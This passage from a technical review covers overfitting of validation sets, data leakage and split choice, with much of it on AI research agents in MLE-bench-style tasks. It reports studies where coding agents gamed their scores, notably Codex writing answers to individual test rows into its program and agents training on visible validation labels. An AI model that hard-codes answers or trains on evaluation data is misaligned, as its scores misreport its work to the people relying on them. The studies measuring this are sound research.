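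That looks like a whole field overfitting its test sets, but the new pictures could also simply be harder. To separate the two explanations, the team compared older models with newer ones. If years of tuning had inflated the scores, the newest models should have lost the most. They lost the least. On CIFAR-10 the relation was close to a straight line,

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.69\times\text{old accuracy} - 72.7,$$

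so a model with 93 per cent on the old pictures would get about 84.5 on the new ones, and a model with 98 per cent would get about 92.9. The ranking of the models hardly changed. The team could also recover the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of the new pictures.

This comparison can't exclude overfitting that inflated every model's score equally, which would be a validation–test gap without a selection gap.

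### Automated tuning

Human competitors bring outside knowledge to their choices, but a tuning program relies almost entirely on the validation score. It tries many values for settings such as the learning rate or the number of decision trees, and keeps the combination that scores best.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models for *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. In each run they tried 30 random settings of one model architecture, then compared the test accuracy of the setting that scored best on validation with that of the setting that scored best on the test set. They present the difference, which is also the selection gap, as the inflation a researcher gets by tuning on the test set.

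| Benchmark | Labelled examples | Mean selection gap, range over eight architectures (points) | Runs with no gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 60,000 | 0.08–0.18 | 48% |
| MNIST-1D (one-dimensional signals) | 4,000 | 0.72–1.56 | 41% |
| MRPC (recognizing paraphrases) | 4,076 | 0.99–1.58 | 13% |

Where there was no gap, the two rules had nearly always picked the same setting, as would be expected if one setting was clearly the best on both sets. The team also scored the CIFAR-10 choices on the 2,000 new pictures that Recht and colleagues collected, and found no difference beyond noise between the validation-chosen and test-chosen settings. This suggests that the small lead of the test-chosen settings was mostly luck on particular test examples, although 2,000 pictures are too few to reliably detect a difference of 0.1 points.

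In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) reanalysed the records of seven earlier tuning studies to examine runs that get worse as they go on, a problem they call overtuning. A run's leaders are the settings that held the best validation score at some point. Overtuning is the current leader's test error minus the lowest test error of any leader so far. If three successive leaders have test errors of 20, 16 and 18 per cent, overtuning is 2 points. Relative overtuning is 2/(20 − 16) = 0.5, because the run has lost half of the 4 points it had gained. If another setting had a test error of 15 per cent but never led on validation, the selection gap would be 3 points, while overtuning would still be 2. The medals that AIDE lost during its 100-hour runs on MLE-bench are an example of overtuning.

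Schneider and colleagues found no overtuning in about 60 per cent of runs, and relative overtuning below 0.1 in about 70 per cent. In about 10 per cent it was above 1, meaning the final setting was worse than the first one tried. These percentages exclude the 38.5 per cent of runs in which no leader improved on the first setting's test score by more than 0.001, because the ratio is unstable or undefined for those runs. Some of them may have got worse from the start, so the share of all runs in which tuning did net harm could be higher or lower than 10 per cent.

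The seven studies also varied widely around the average. One had almost no overtuning, while in two others it affected more than half the runs and was severe in over 15 per cent.

Part of the difference comes from the amount of data. Schneider and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 14,400 runs on yes-or-no tasks with 500 to 5,000 labelled examples, each run trying 500 random settings. With 500 examples and a single validation split of 100, the fitted validation–test gap for a simple linear classifier was 3.0 points of accuracy and the selection gap was 1.1. For CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, the gaps were 5.1 and 1.8. Replacing the single split with 5-fold cross-validation repeated five times reduced the validation–test gap by 2.8 points on average, but the selection gap by only 0.7. Having 5,000 labelled examples instead of 500 reduced the two gaps by 2.6 and 1.0 points.

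Random search does not adapt to earlier scores, so these runs test only the effect of reusing a validation set. Bayesian optimization uses a model of the scores so far to choose the next setting, so it should do worse than random search if adaptation is the main danger. Compared with random search, the Bayesian optimization program HEBO raised the odds of some overtuning by about 9 per cent, but where overtuning occurred it was typically about a quarter smaller, and the selection gap was 0.2 points smaller. *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026) also found that validation and test results improved together for all the search methods it compared.

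### Drawing a new split for every candidate

Tuning programs normally score every setting on the same split, so that the errors the settings share cancel when their scores are compared. In *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization*, Nagler, Schneider and colleagues (2024) instead drew a new random split for each setting, and the final model was often better than with a fixed split.

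The theory explains when reshuffling the split should help. If the program validates on a fifth of the data, its score has about five times the error variance of a 5-fold cross-validation score, which uses every example once for validation. Reshuffling leaves that variance unchanged but reduces the covariance between the errors of different settings. Two random fifths of a dataset share on average only a fifth of their examples, so the covariance falls to a fifth of what it was.

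If ten similar settings are all close to the best, an unlucky fixed split can underrate all ten at once, and a worse setting wins. Reshuffling scores each setting on a different split, so at least one of the ten will probably score well, though a poor setting can also get a lucky split. Reshuffling therefore helps when many settings are about equally good and their errors are only weakly correlated. If the errors are strongly correlated, a fixed split raises or lowers all the scores together and preserves their order, so reshuffling only adds noise.

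Nagler and colleagues tried 500 random settings per run and measured performance mainly by ROC AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Reshuffling a single split gave final models about as good as those from ordinary 5-fold cross-validation, with a fifth of the model fits. Reshuffling made little difference to cross-validation. When the metric was log loss, which heavily punishes confident mistakes, and samples were small, reshuffling usually made the result worse.

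Schneider and colleagues reanalysed these runs and found that, for single splits scored by ROC AUC, reshuffling reduced the selection gap by about 0.6 points on a 100-point scale but increased the validation–test gap by 5.5 points. The program chose better settings, but their validation scores were less accurate estimates of test performance. With reshuffling, the highest of 500 scores tends to come from a good setting that was also scored on an easy split.

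These results don't justify letting an agent rewrite its validation code halfway through a run. Reshuffling draws every split at random by the same rule, whereas a rewrite can also change the metric or the size of the split. Successive scripts in a search like AIDE's also often differ by a single change, so their errors are probably strongly correlated, in which case a fixed split is better according to the theory.

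### Research agents that see only a score

A language model can write any training script, so it has many more ways to overfit a validation set than a tuning program, which only chooses among options that someone else has specified. Bertran and colleagues tested whether language models overfit validation sets in practice.

The researchers used eight datasets: census records, synthetic gene-expression data, film-review sentiment, CIFAR-10, ImageNet, and data for training an image generator, predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, and training a language model on Wikipedia text. For validation, they set aside 5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) for the language model and 5,000 to 50,000 examples for each of the other tasks. They kept an equally large holdout for their own use.

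An agent based on Claude Opus, called the explorer, repeatedly edited a training script, trained a model and submitted it to an outside program that returned its validation score. The agent's workspace did not contain the validation examples. The prompt was neutral and told the agent to try a range of approaches. After up to several hundred rounds, validation and holdout scores were still close on all eight datasets.

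Bertran and colleagues think this happens because good strategies can be described briefly. A successful script may have taken hundreds of experiments to find, but another expert could rebuild it from a few words about the architecture, optimizer and learning rate. A description that short can't encode the peculiarities of thousands of validation examples.

The test used all 41 checkpoints at which an explorer had reached a new best score. A second agent read the explorer's records and compressed the strategy into a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens. A third agent, the reproducer, received only this prompt, the training data and some starter code. It never saw the explorer's code or any validation score. The reproducer matched the explorer on 38 of the 41 checkpoints at both prompt lengths. All three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

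A reproducer counts as matching the explorer if its validation result is no more than 5 per cent worse in relative terms, which is lenient on some tasks. On film reviews, accuracy ended near 94 per cent, so a reproducer needed only about 90 to pass. Reproducers given no strategy reached 91.1 per cent on the holdout, so the pass on that dataset is weak evidence that the prompt conveyed the strategy. The gene-expression task is more informative because accuracy ended near 75 per cent, while reproducers without a strategy reached only about 62. The team also took one language-modelling strategy with about 30 non-default choices and shortened it step by step. Performance held down to 16 tokens and fell sharply at 8, when the prompt no longer included the batch size and two details of the architecture.

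### The description-length bound and the ladder

The idea that short strategies can't overfit much has a mathematical form. For candidates fixed in advance, the union bound gives a margin that grows with the logarithm of their number. An adaptive agent's candidates are not fixed, but suppose that everything it learned from the validation set has to pass through a message, and that there are only $M$ possible messages. With the training data and the random seeds held constant, each message leads to one particular model. There are then at most $M$ models that could come out, and one can list them before seeing any validation label. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the validation score of every one of them is within

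$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true score, including the one that the agent finally picks.

This guarantee is still weak for 32-token prompts. With an assumed vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, $n$ = 5,000 and $\delta$ = 0.05, the margin is about 20 points. Counting every possible history of 49 exact accuracy scores instead gives about 21 points. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose because it counts every meaningless string of tokens as a possible strategy. The bound also covers the reproducer's model, not the explorer's, so the reproduction experiment supports their explanation but doesn't tightly limit the explorer's error.

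Bertran and colleagues get a much tighter limit by restricting what the explorer sees. Blum and Hardt proposed a way to do this for competition leaderboards in *The Ladder* (2015). Their mechanism rounds the published score and updates it only when a submission beats the previous best. Bertran and colleagues' version returns a single bit, "improved" or "not improved".

They allow 50 submissions and stop after 7 improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement because there is nothing to beat. By the seventh improvement, the explorer has learned only which 6 of the other 49 submissions were improvements. The number of possibilities is

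$$\binom{49}{6}\approx 14\text{ million},$$

whereas 49 exact scores on 5,000 examples have a number of possible histories that is 182 digits long. The team divides the 5 per cent chance of failure equally among the seven checkpoints, so each gets $\delta$ = 0.05/7. With 5,000 validation examples, the margin is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2\times 14{,}000{,}000\times 7/0.05)}{10{,}000}}\approx 0.047,$$

or 4.7 points at the seventh improvement. At the first improvement there is only one possible history, and the margin is 2.4 points. The experimenter has to fix the limits of 50 and 7 before the run, because choosing them afterwards would invalidate the count.

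On the five classification tasks, the one-bit explorers' validation and holdout scores differed by 0.0 to 1.9 points. Some of that difference is chance, because two independent samples of 5,000 typically differ by about half a point at 94 per cent accuracy. A sharper inequality for right-or-wrong scoring narrowed the guaranteed margins to between 0.6 and 2.5 points, and all the observed gaps fell within them. In several cases the intervals for early and late checkpoints did not overlap, so the improvement between them was more than a better fit to the validation set.

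On all eight datasets, with three runs per condition, explorers that saw only one bit did as well on the holdout as explorers that saw full scores, or slightly better. The strategies agents choose between apparently differ enough that agents need only the direction of the change. However, *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes a vulnerability in the original Ladder that leads to severe overfitting of the leaderboard when the sample is small.

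### When the agent can read the validation examples

Bertran and colleagues also tried to make their agents overfit. They put the validation examples and labels in the explorer's workspace and told it that its only objective was to maximize the validation score. On five of the eight datasets they also shrank the validation set, to 200 images for CIFAR-10 and 500 for ImageNet, and on CIFAR-10 they added wrong labels.

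At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10 per cent better than the holdout result in relative terms (for example, 89 per cent on validation and 80 on the holdout). The agents had found that training on the validation examples was the easiest way to raise the validation score. Some fine-tuned a finished model on them, and others mixed them into the training data.

Reproducers could not match these gains from a short description. With a 128-token prompt, they fell more than 5 per cent short of the explorer's validation result at all 38 of these checkpoints, but at only 6 of the other 64. Such a failure could therefore serve as a test for overfitting, at least when the overfitting is this blatant.

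The prompt, the access to labels and often the size of the validation set all changed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Two other experiments help a little to separate their effects.

Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, asked two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to write a program that identifies Quran verses in imperfect speech transcripts. The prompt was not aggressive. The agents could see the transcripts of the 258 recordings used to score their programs, and there was no holdout. Codex wrote answers to individual test rows into its program in all three of its runs, which Claude Code never did, and each final version of Codex's program contained 19 to 41 verse numbers. Codex's average error score was 0.007, compared with 0.078 for Claude Code.

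The researchers then repeated the experiment with a held-out test set, told the agents about it, stopped showing the correct answers in failure reports and isolated the runs from each other. The memorized answers disappeared and Codex's large lead shrank, though its general method still did somewhat better than Claude Code's on the held-out recordings. Several things again changed at once, so the repeat doesn't show which change made the difference, but the first study is enough to show that an agent can exploit visible answers even when the prompt doesn't push it to.

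The second experiment is in *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of how fast AI agents operate a computer. The goal was to pick 32 of the 107 tasks that would predict a model's score on the full set. A coding agent received the results of six models and repeatedly revised its method for selecting the tasks. After each attempt it received a validation error, computed by fitting the method to five models and predicting the sixth. Over 34 methods this error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error on a seventh model, whose results the agent never had, rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

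One held-out model is weak evidence, but the validation error of 0.01 clearly did not predict the error on that model. The agent had more than 600 task results, but they came from only six models, and the method had to work for a new model. The Kaggle competition with 4,000 recordings from seven people had the same weakness. In both cases, the margin of error depends on the number of independent models or people, which is far smaller than the number of rows.

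### Safeguards that an agent's own split may lack

The reassuring results in Bertran and colleagues' main experiments depended on large validation sets that the experimenters had made. They split the evaluation data at random, so validation and holdout examples came from the same source, and they set aside at least 5,000 examples for validation. If an agent holds out a fifth of 1,000 labelled rows, it has 200 validation examples, and the ladder's margin at the seventh improvement would be about 23 points instead of 4.7.

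The experimenters also scored every candidate with the same program. An AIDE-style search lacks this safeguard, because each script can contain its own evaluation code. The formulas for validation-set reuse don't cover the resulting errors, since they assume that each score is a correctly computed average over the validation examples.

In the main experiments, an outside program also kept the validation labels out of the agents' reach, as one does in AIRA2. An agent that makes its own split always has these labels, because they are part of its training file. Most scripts presumably try not to train on them, but only the agent's own code keeps the training and validation data separate.

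Even in the main experiments, the experimenters could not fully rule out leakage from the validation set. The description-length argument requires that information about the validation set reaches the final model only through the prompt or the bits, but a language model may have been trained on the same public datasets. Its training data certainly included descriptions of training recipes that researchers selected over many years using the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images, and half of the standard evaluation images served as the validation set here. A short prompt that names such a recipe can therefore carry more information about the validation images than its length suggests.

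Bertran and colleagues reply that the explorers improved gradually instead of starting with their best model, and that reproducers failed when the prompt was too short. For the ImageNet task, they also banned pretrained models. They add that small gaps between validation and holdout scores are consistent with agents not exploiting memorized data. That last argument is weak for the public datasets whose validation and holdout sets are random halves of one evaluation set, because a model that had memorized both halves would also show a small gap. The synthetic gene-expression data avoids this problem, and the team suggests repeating the experiments on datasets collected after the language model's training ended.

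## Splits that do not resemble the test set

A larger validation split reduces sampling error and the winner's curse, but it doesn't correct the bias that can arise when an agent scores its candidates on examples that differ systematically from the official test set.

To separate the two problems, let $a_V$ be the accuracy a candidate would have on an unlimited supply of examples made the same way as the agent's validation split. Let $a_T$ be its accuracy on an unlimited supply of examples like those in the official test set. The validation–test gap is then

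$$v-t=(v-a_V)+(a_V-a_T)+(a_T-t).$$

The first and last brackets are sampling errors. The middle bracket does not depend on the number of examples. If it is 6 points and the candidate's true test accuracy is 80 per cent, a validation split of 20,000 examples will give a score of about 86 per cent, with a standard error of only 0.25 points.

Repeating random cross-validation doesn't correct a mismatch between the validation split and the test set. Baygin and colleagues give the example of 600 short brain recordings from 30 people. Every random partition puts recordings from the same people in both the training and validation sets, so the scores agree closely, but they all measure performance on people whose recordings were also used for training.

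### Where the difference comes from

The agent may prepare the data before splitting it, which can leak validation labels into the features. Target encoding, for example, converts a column with many distinct values, such as postcode, into numbers by replacing each value with the average label of the rows that share it. Suppose only two labelled flats share a postcode, one in the training part with a rent of €700 and one in the validation split with a rent of €1,100. If the agent computes the averages before splitting, both flats get €900, which is partly based on the validation flat's own rent. The rents in the official test set are withheld, so test flats don't get this advantage.

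Duplicates have a similar effect. If a landlord advertised flat A twice and the two adverts fall on opposite sides of the split, the rule that copies the closest flat's rent predicts A's rent exactly.

Rows can also be related without being identical. A hospital dataset might contain ten scans of each patient. If nine are in the training split and the tenth is in the validation split, a model can predict the diagnosis by identifying the patient. This inflates the validation score if the test patients are new. If the test set consists of later scans of the same patients, identifying them is a legitimate way to predict the diagnosis.

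A random validation split is misleading when the test set lies in the future. If days are split at random, a model of a shop's sales can estimate a Wednesday's sales from the Tuesday before and the Thursday after, but for a test week that follows all the training data, it has only earlier days.

The test set may also contain a different mix of cases from the labelled data. Suppose a rent model is off by €60 on average in the city centre and by €140 in the suburbs. If 80 per cent of the labelled flats are central, a random validation split gives an average error of €76. If only half of the test flats are central, the test error is €100. A change in the mix of labels has a similar effect. A classifier that is right on 95 per cent of healthy leaves and 60 per cent of diseased ones is 91.5 per cent accurate when a tenth of the leaves are diseased, and 77.5 per cent accurate when half are.

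Even with a perfect split, an agent can compute the wrong metric. In one MLE-bench task, which Chan and colleagues reproduce in full, the agent must predict the strength of the magnetic interaction between pairs of atoms. The official metric takes the logarithm of the mean absolute error for each type of pair and averages over the types, so rare types count as much as common ones. Suppose 90 per cent of the pairs are of one type and 10 per cent of another. Candidate P has an error of 1.0 on both types, and candidate Q has 1.1 on the common type and 0.5 on the rare one. The plain mean absolute error is 1.00 for P and 1.04 for Q, so an agent that uses it picks P. On the official metric, where lower is better, P gets 0 and Q gets −0.30, so the agent has picked the worse candidate.

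### Leaks in the split and leaks in the dataset

A leak caused by the agent's own split makes the validation score higher than the official one. If the leak is already in the dataset, both scores can be too high, and the problem appears only when someone uses the model. The table shows invented accuracies for a model that would get 80 per cent without the leak.

| Location of the leak | Validation | Official test | In use |
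|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the agent's split | 95 | 80 | 80 |
| In all the labelled and test data | 95 | 95 | 80 |
| Only in the official test files | 80 | 95 | 80 |

The last column is generous, because a model that relied on a leaking column may have learned little else.

MLE-bench contains examples of the second and third rows. In one competition, the agent predicts which online requests for a free pizza succeeded, and a column in the data gives the username of the person who sent the pizza, if known. Chan and colleagues list this among the benchmark's known issues, say that it makes perfect prediction trivial, and recommend dropping the competition. An agent that used the column would get near-perfect validation and official scores. Its estimate of the official score would be accurate, but the model would be useless for predicting whether a new request would succeed.

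In three other competitions (recognizing gestures, locating smartphones and marking structures in kidney tissue), files supplied with the test inputs reveal the answers. The benchmark team postponed the fixes to a second version to avoid invalidating existing leaderboard entries.

### Controlled measurements of leakage

Researchers, not agents, built all the pipelines in the following experiments, so the results show how much a given mistake inflates a score but not how often agents make it. Finding out how often requires auditing the agents' code.

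Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, compared five mistakes on eight small classification datasets, two of them synthetic. For each mistake, he trained three kinds of model on five random splits of each dataset, once with the mistake and once without it, which made 600 pairs. The table gives the change in ROC AUC on a 100-point scale.

| Mistake | Mean inflation | Range over the eight datasets |
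|---|---|---|
| Target encoding computed on all rows | 2.42 | 0.01 to 9.79 |
| Choosing the best input columns using all labels | 1.93 | 0.00 to 5.11 |
| Copying 20% of the held-out rows into the training set | 1.52 | −0.02 to 4.82 |
| Standardizing columns using all rows | −0.01 | −0.17 to 0.06 |
| Filling missing values with medians of all rows | −0.11 | −0.65 to 0.14 |

The last two mistakes, which use the held-out inputs but not their labels, made almost no difference. Sharma warns that this does not mean all label-free preparation is safe, because earlier theoretical work showed that some kinds can bias a validation score in either direction.

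The target-encoding test added a column of random categories unrelated to the labels, with about five rows per category, so any gain had to come from the leak. On a wine dataset, the models already had an AUC of 0.997, so the leak could add almost nothing. The largest inflation, 9.79 points, was on a survey about extramarital affairs, where the AUC without leakage was 0.703.

The survey was also the largest dataset, with 6,366 rows, but the extra rows brought more categories rather than more rows per category, so each held-out label still contributed about a fifth of its own encoded value. In a separate test with one type of model, the inflation fell from 5.87 points with two rows per category to 2.87 with five, 1.24 with ten and 0.61 with fifty. An agent that target-encodes a column of customer numbers will get inflation near the high end of that range, however many customers are in the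 data.

These figures probably understate the gap an agent would see between its validation score and its official score, because Sharma compared the leaked score with that of a clean pipeline. Real test inputs contain no labels, so the leaked model's reliance on a worthless column is likely to push its official score below the clean pipeline's.

Leaks can also change which model the agent chooses, because they raise some models' scores more than others. Copied rows raised AUC by 2.55 points for random forests, which combine many decision trees, but by only 0.65 for logistic regression. Such a split would overstate the forest's performance relative to logistic regression by about 1.9 points. Leaked column selection favored logistic regression instead, adding about 2.5 points to its AUC and 0.74 to that of forests.

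### Related examples on both sides

Sharma's benchmark did not cover related rows or time. In *Refnd*, Lavertu, Côté and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of related rows using a dataset of 11,059 antimicrobial peptides, short chains of amino acids that stop microbes from growing. The task is to predict how strongly a peptide acts against the bacterium *E. coli*. Many of the peptides are slight variants of one another, and similar peptides tend to have similar strengths.

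They compared three ways of splitting the data. The first was random. The second grouped similar sequences with MMseqs2, a standard tool that is fast but misses some similar pairs, and kept each group on one side of the split. The third used Refnd, a method they developed. Refnd links peptides whose sequences are more than 50 per cent identical, divides the resulting network into densely connected groups, and assigns each group to one side. It then deletes any training peptide still linked to a test peptide. Because this leaves less training data, they reduced the other training sets to the same size, on average 5,193 peptides. The table gives the correlation between predicted and measured strength, averaged over ten splits of each kind.

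| Split | Linear model | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.599 | 0.664 |
| MMseqs2 groups | 0.553 | 0.575 |
| Refnd groups | 0.516 | 0.505 |

The network's lead of 0.065 on random splits disappears on the strictest splits. Lavertu and colleagues suggest that part of the lead came from recognizing families of peptides. In one random split, the network's correlation was 0.729 on test peptides at least 80 per cent identical to one in the training set, and 0.498 on those with no training peptide more than 50 per cent identical. The network still beat the linear model on this second group, where the linear model's correlation was 0.448, but the group had only 231 peptides, too few to settle whether the network's advantage on unfamiliar families is real.

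A validation split should be as hard as the test set, so the strictest split is not always the right one. If the official test set is a random sample of the same peptides, 0.664 is a good estimate of the network's test score. An agent that validated on Refnd groups would expect 0.505 instead and might submit the linear model, losing 0.065.

Grouping does not always have a clear effect. Shulman (2026), in *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics*, trained models to predict the motion of a 27-gram drone from short windows of recorded flights. In one condition, he replaced a quarter of the 16,000 training windows with windows from the 26 flights used for evaluation. Nine-tenths of these came from the same stretches of flight that he scored, so the leak was unusually strong. The average position error after one second fell from 0.299 to 0.262 metres, or 12.1 per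 cent, but the 95 per cent interval for the difference just included zero. By the rule he set in advance, the main result was negative, although the errors after half a second and after two seconds differed clearly. An earlier version of the experiment had found a large gap, but its two conditions differed in more than the leak.

The effect was also small in *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), a study of how to detect false answers from language models. Its dataset contains several questions about each scientist. One detector had an AUC of 0.917 when the questions were split at random and 0.908 when all questions about a person were kept on the same side of the split. The procedures also differed slightly, because only the second figure came from cross-validation.

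### Choosing a split by looking at the test inputs

An agent has the official test inputs, so it can compare them with the training data to choose a validation split. If no patient number appears in both, it should hold out whole patients. If all the test dates follow the training dates, it should hold out the latest labelled period, leaving a gap before it if one separates the training and test dates. It can also search for test rows that occur in the training data and keep a similar share of duplicates in its validation split. To set the similarity threshold for grouping examples, Lavertu and colleagues recommend measuring how far each real-world case is from its nearest training example, then picking the threshold that gives the held-out examples similar distances. An agent could use the official test inputs as the real-world cases.

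An agent can use adversarial validation to look for differences between the training and test sets that no single column makes obvious. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) describes the steps. The agent removes the labels, marks every training row 0 and every test row 1, and trains a classifier to tell them apart, scoring it by cross-validation. An AUC near 0.5 means the classifier can't distinguish the two sets, and an AUC near 1 means it easily can.

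You can calculate the AUC for a single column by hand. Here are the eight flats from the rent example, each with an invented listing week.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G (test) | H (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area (m²) | 30 | 38 | 50 | 55 | 70 | 82 | 45 | 75 |
| Week listed | 9 | 3 | 12 | 6 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 14 |

Pairing each test flat with each training flat gives 12 pairs. The test flat is larger in 7 of them, so floor area has an AUC of 7/12, or 0.58. The test flat was listed later in 11 of them, so listing week has an AUC of 11/12, or 0.92. With so few flats, the 0.92 could still be luck, since 2 of the 28 possible choices of two test flats would give listing week an AUC at least that high.

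If the agent uses the hint, it holds out the two latest labelled flats, C and F. The closest-size rule then has an error of €120, compared with €100 in the original cross-validation and €140 on the official test set. Two flats are too few to draw conclusions about rents, but the procedure is the same with 100,000 rows.

The classifier's output can also correct the validation score directly. Let $\pi(x)$ be its estimated probability that a row with inputs $x$ came from the test set. The agent gives each validation row the weight

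$$w(x)=\frac{\pi(x)}{1-\pi(x)}\times\frac{n_{\text{train}}}{n_{\text{test}}},$$

which is how much more common such rows are in the test set than in the training data. In the example with city and suburban flats, suppose there are 1,000 flats in each set. Central flats make up 800 of the training set and 500 of the test set, so their weight is 0.625. Suburban flats make up 200 and 500, so theirs is 2.5. The weighted error is

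$$0.8\times0.625\times60+0.2\times2.5\times140=100,$$

which matches the official error of €100. The correction costs precision, because a fifth of the validation rows now carry half the weight.

*Adversarial Validation Approach to Concept Drift Problem in User Targeting Automation Systems* (Uber, 2020) uses the same probability to find the columns and training rows that differ most from the test data. Another option is to hold out the training rows that most resemble the test rows and validate on those. *Generalizing Fault Detection Against Domain Shifts Using Stratification-Aware Cross-Validation* (2020) describes this method and notes that it usually requires prior information about the test data.

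Kim and Lee (2023), in *Lightweight Boosting Models for User Response Prediction Using Adversarial Validation*, applied adversarial validation in a competition to predict whether people would install an advertised app. The test data came from day 67, so they validated on day 66. Their validation scores still differed widely from their leaderboard scores, especially with certain columns included. They trained a separate classifier on each column and removed every column with an AUC of 0.75 or more. Their entry finished ninth.

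Kim and Lee did not report a run with those columns left in, so the benefit of removing them is unknown. The validation and leaderboard rankings still differed. CatBoost had the lowest validation error, at 0.3599 compared with 0.3610 for LightGBM, another tree-based model. On the leaderboard, which used a rescaled version of the error, LightGBM was better, at 6.059 compared with 6.107. Kim and Lee could see the leaderboard and submitted LightGBM, but an agent with only the validation scores would have submitted CatBoost.

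### What the test inputs cannot show

Adversarial validation compares only inputs, so it can't detect a change in how the labels depend on them. Suppose a new law cuts every rent by a tenth between the training period and the test period. The flats have the same sizes and locations as before, so the classifier's AUC is 0.5, but a model trained on the old rents overestimates the rent of almost every flat. An agent can check whether the relationship has changed in the past by training on early periods and validating on later ones, but the next change may be different.

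The check also fails to detect a leak that affects the whole dataset. For example, the username column in the pizza data can look the same in the training and test sets and still reveal the answer in both.

A high AUC can also be a false alarm. If the rows are numbered in order and the test rows come last, the row number separates the two sets perfectly, but this doesn't matter as long as the prediction model doesn't use the row number. Grouped data can raise the AUC as well. If each patient has many scans, all in the same set, a flexible classifier can memorize which patients belong to which set, even if the two groups of patients are medically alike. To find out whether the patients really differ, the agent has to keep each patient's scans together when it scores this classifier too.

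### How MLE-bench rebuilt its test sets

How much these errors affect agents on MLE-bench depends on how Chan and colleagues, who built the benchmark, divided the data. Among other screening criteria, they required a competition's training and test sets to come from the same distribution, so that a new split of the public training data would be feasible. This should have removed the competitions with the most severe shifts from the benchmark.

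The team held out the final week of shopping data and whole patients in the lung-disease task, and it also preserved the structure of several other competitions. In others, the rebuilt test set may be easier to imitate with a validation split than the original.

| Task | Original test set | Rebuilt test set |
|---|---|---|
| Whale calls | three days of recordings, with four for training | two of the four training days |
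| Smartphone positions | 41 dates | 5 of the 41 training dates |
| Scans of the digestive tract | some new patients, some further days of known patients | same pattern |
| Skin cancer | 10,982 images | 2 of the 16 training files, chosen arbitrarily |
| Wildlife photographs | cameras not used for training | same proportion of images as before; no grouping mentioned |
| Spoken commands | speakers not in the training data | speakers not kept separate |

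In the spoken-commands task, some speakers appear in both the training and test sets. Chan and colleagues list this overlap as a known error, along with a range of test labels that is much too wide. If an agent validates on a random split of the recordings, its validation split will contain familiar voices, but so will the test set. On the original task, where the test speakers were new, the same agent would have overestimated its score.

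The wildlife task could be a second case. *The iWildCam 2020 Competition Dataset* (2020) explains that the organizers designed the original competition to test whether models work at new locations. If the rebuilt split divides photographs without regard to camera, models no longer have to work at new locations. The skin-cancer task has a similar problem if images of one patient are spread over several files.

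A mismatch can also make an agent too pessimistic. Agents read the original competition description, and the benchmark's instructions warn them that the new data may differ slightly from that description. An agent that reads that the test data comes from new speakers or cameras, and so holds out whole groups, would be validating on a harder problem than the one it is graded on. It would look worse calibrated than an agent that split at random without thinking.

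The benchmark team's check with sample submissions is weak evidence on whether the rebuilt test sets are easier. Those files often contain the same prediction for every row, so familiar speakers or cameras would not improve their scores. The team also reports that gold-medal submissions gave results consistent with the human leaderboards. This is stronger evidence because the models behind those submissions could benefit from familiar speakers or cameras.

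Results on MLE-bench probably understate how far agents' validation scores would have been from the official scores in the original competitions, though nobody has measured by how much. Roelofs and colleagues' study provides indirect evidence, because the Kaggle competition with a non-random test division had an unusually large gap.

Experimenters could probably measure the effect of this mismatch directly. For at least four MLE-bench competitions, three about abusive comments and one about recognizing sounds, the original test labels are public and the benchmark uses them. An experimenter could run the same agent twice on each competition, once with the original test set and once with a random tenth of the training data as the test set, and compare the gaps between validation and test scores.

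## Experiments that give the search or the final choice access to test scores

An agent can lose medals by working on the wrong candidates during the search or by submitting the wrong one at the end. Experimenters with the test labels can measure both losses by using test scores instead of validation scores for one or both of these decisions. Toledo and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment of this kind.

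### Four agents and three conditions

The experiments used MLE-bench Lite, a subset of 22 mostly easier tasks. Each run lasted 24 hours on one GPU, with a four-hour limit on each script. DeepSeek R1 wrote the code in the experiments described here, and the main results average 20 runs per task, or 440 runs per agent. The validation scores came from 5-fold cross-validation.

The four agents use these scores differently. The team's rebuilt AIDE and a version of it with revised prompts are both greedy. The revised version is prompted to try simple changes first and more ambitious ones after several attempts to improve the same candidate.

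The other two agents combine the revised prompts with less greedy searches. The evolutionary agent keeps a fixed number of candidates, picks parents with probability proportional to their scores, and replaces the weakest candidates with the offspring. The tree-search agent starts at the root of its tree of scripts and repeatedly moves from a script $u$ to whichever child $v$ has the highest value of

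$$Q(v)+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(u)}{N(v)}}.$$

Here $Q(v)$ is the average score of $v$ and its descendants, $N$ counts visits, and $c$ sets how strongly the search favours rarely visited branches.

Toledo and colleagues compared three conditions:

- **Validation throughout:** validation scores guide the search and determine the final choice, as in normal use. The rebuilt AIDE won medals in 39.8 per cent of runs, the other greedy agent in 45.5 per cent and the tree-search agent in about 47 per cent.
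- **Oracle selection:** validation scores guide the search, but the experimenter submits the candidate with the best test score.
- **Test throughout:** test scores guide the search and determine the final choice.

Oracle selection alone raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the agent. The table compares this with using test scores throughout.

| Agent | Gain from test scores throughout (points) | Share of that gain from oracle selection alone |
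|---|---|---|
| AIDE (greedy) | 16.6 | over 60% |
| Greedy, revised prompts | 15.0 | over 60% |
| Evolutionary | 12.4 | all |
| Tree search | 9.4 | all |

The evolutionary and tree-search agents had already found candidates good enough to win the extra medals but failed to submit them. For the greedy agents, guiding the search with test scores added roughly another 2 to 7 points. This difference makes sense because one inflated score can misdirect a greedy search for hours, whereas tree search averages the scores in a branch and evolution keeps several candidates.

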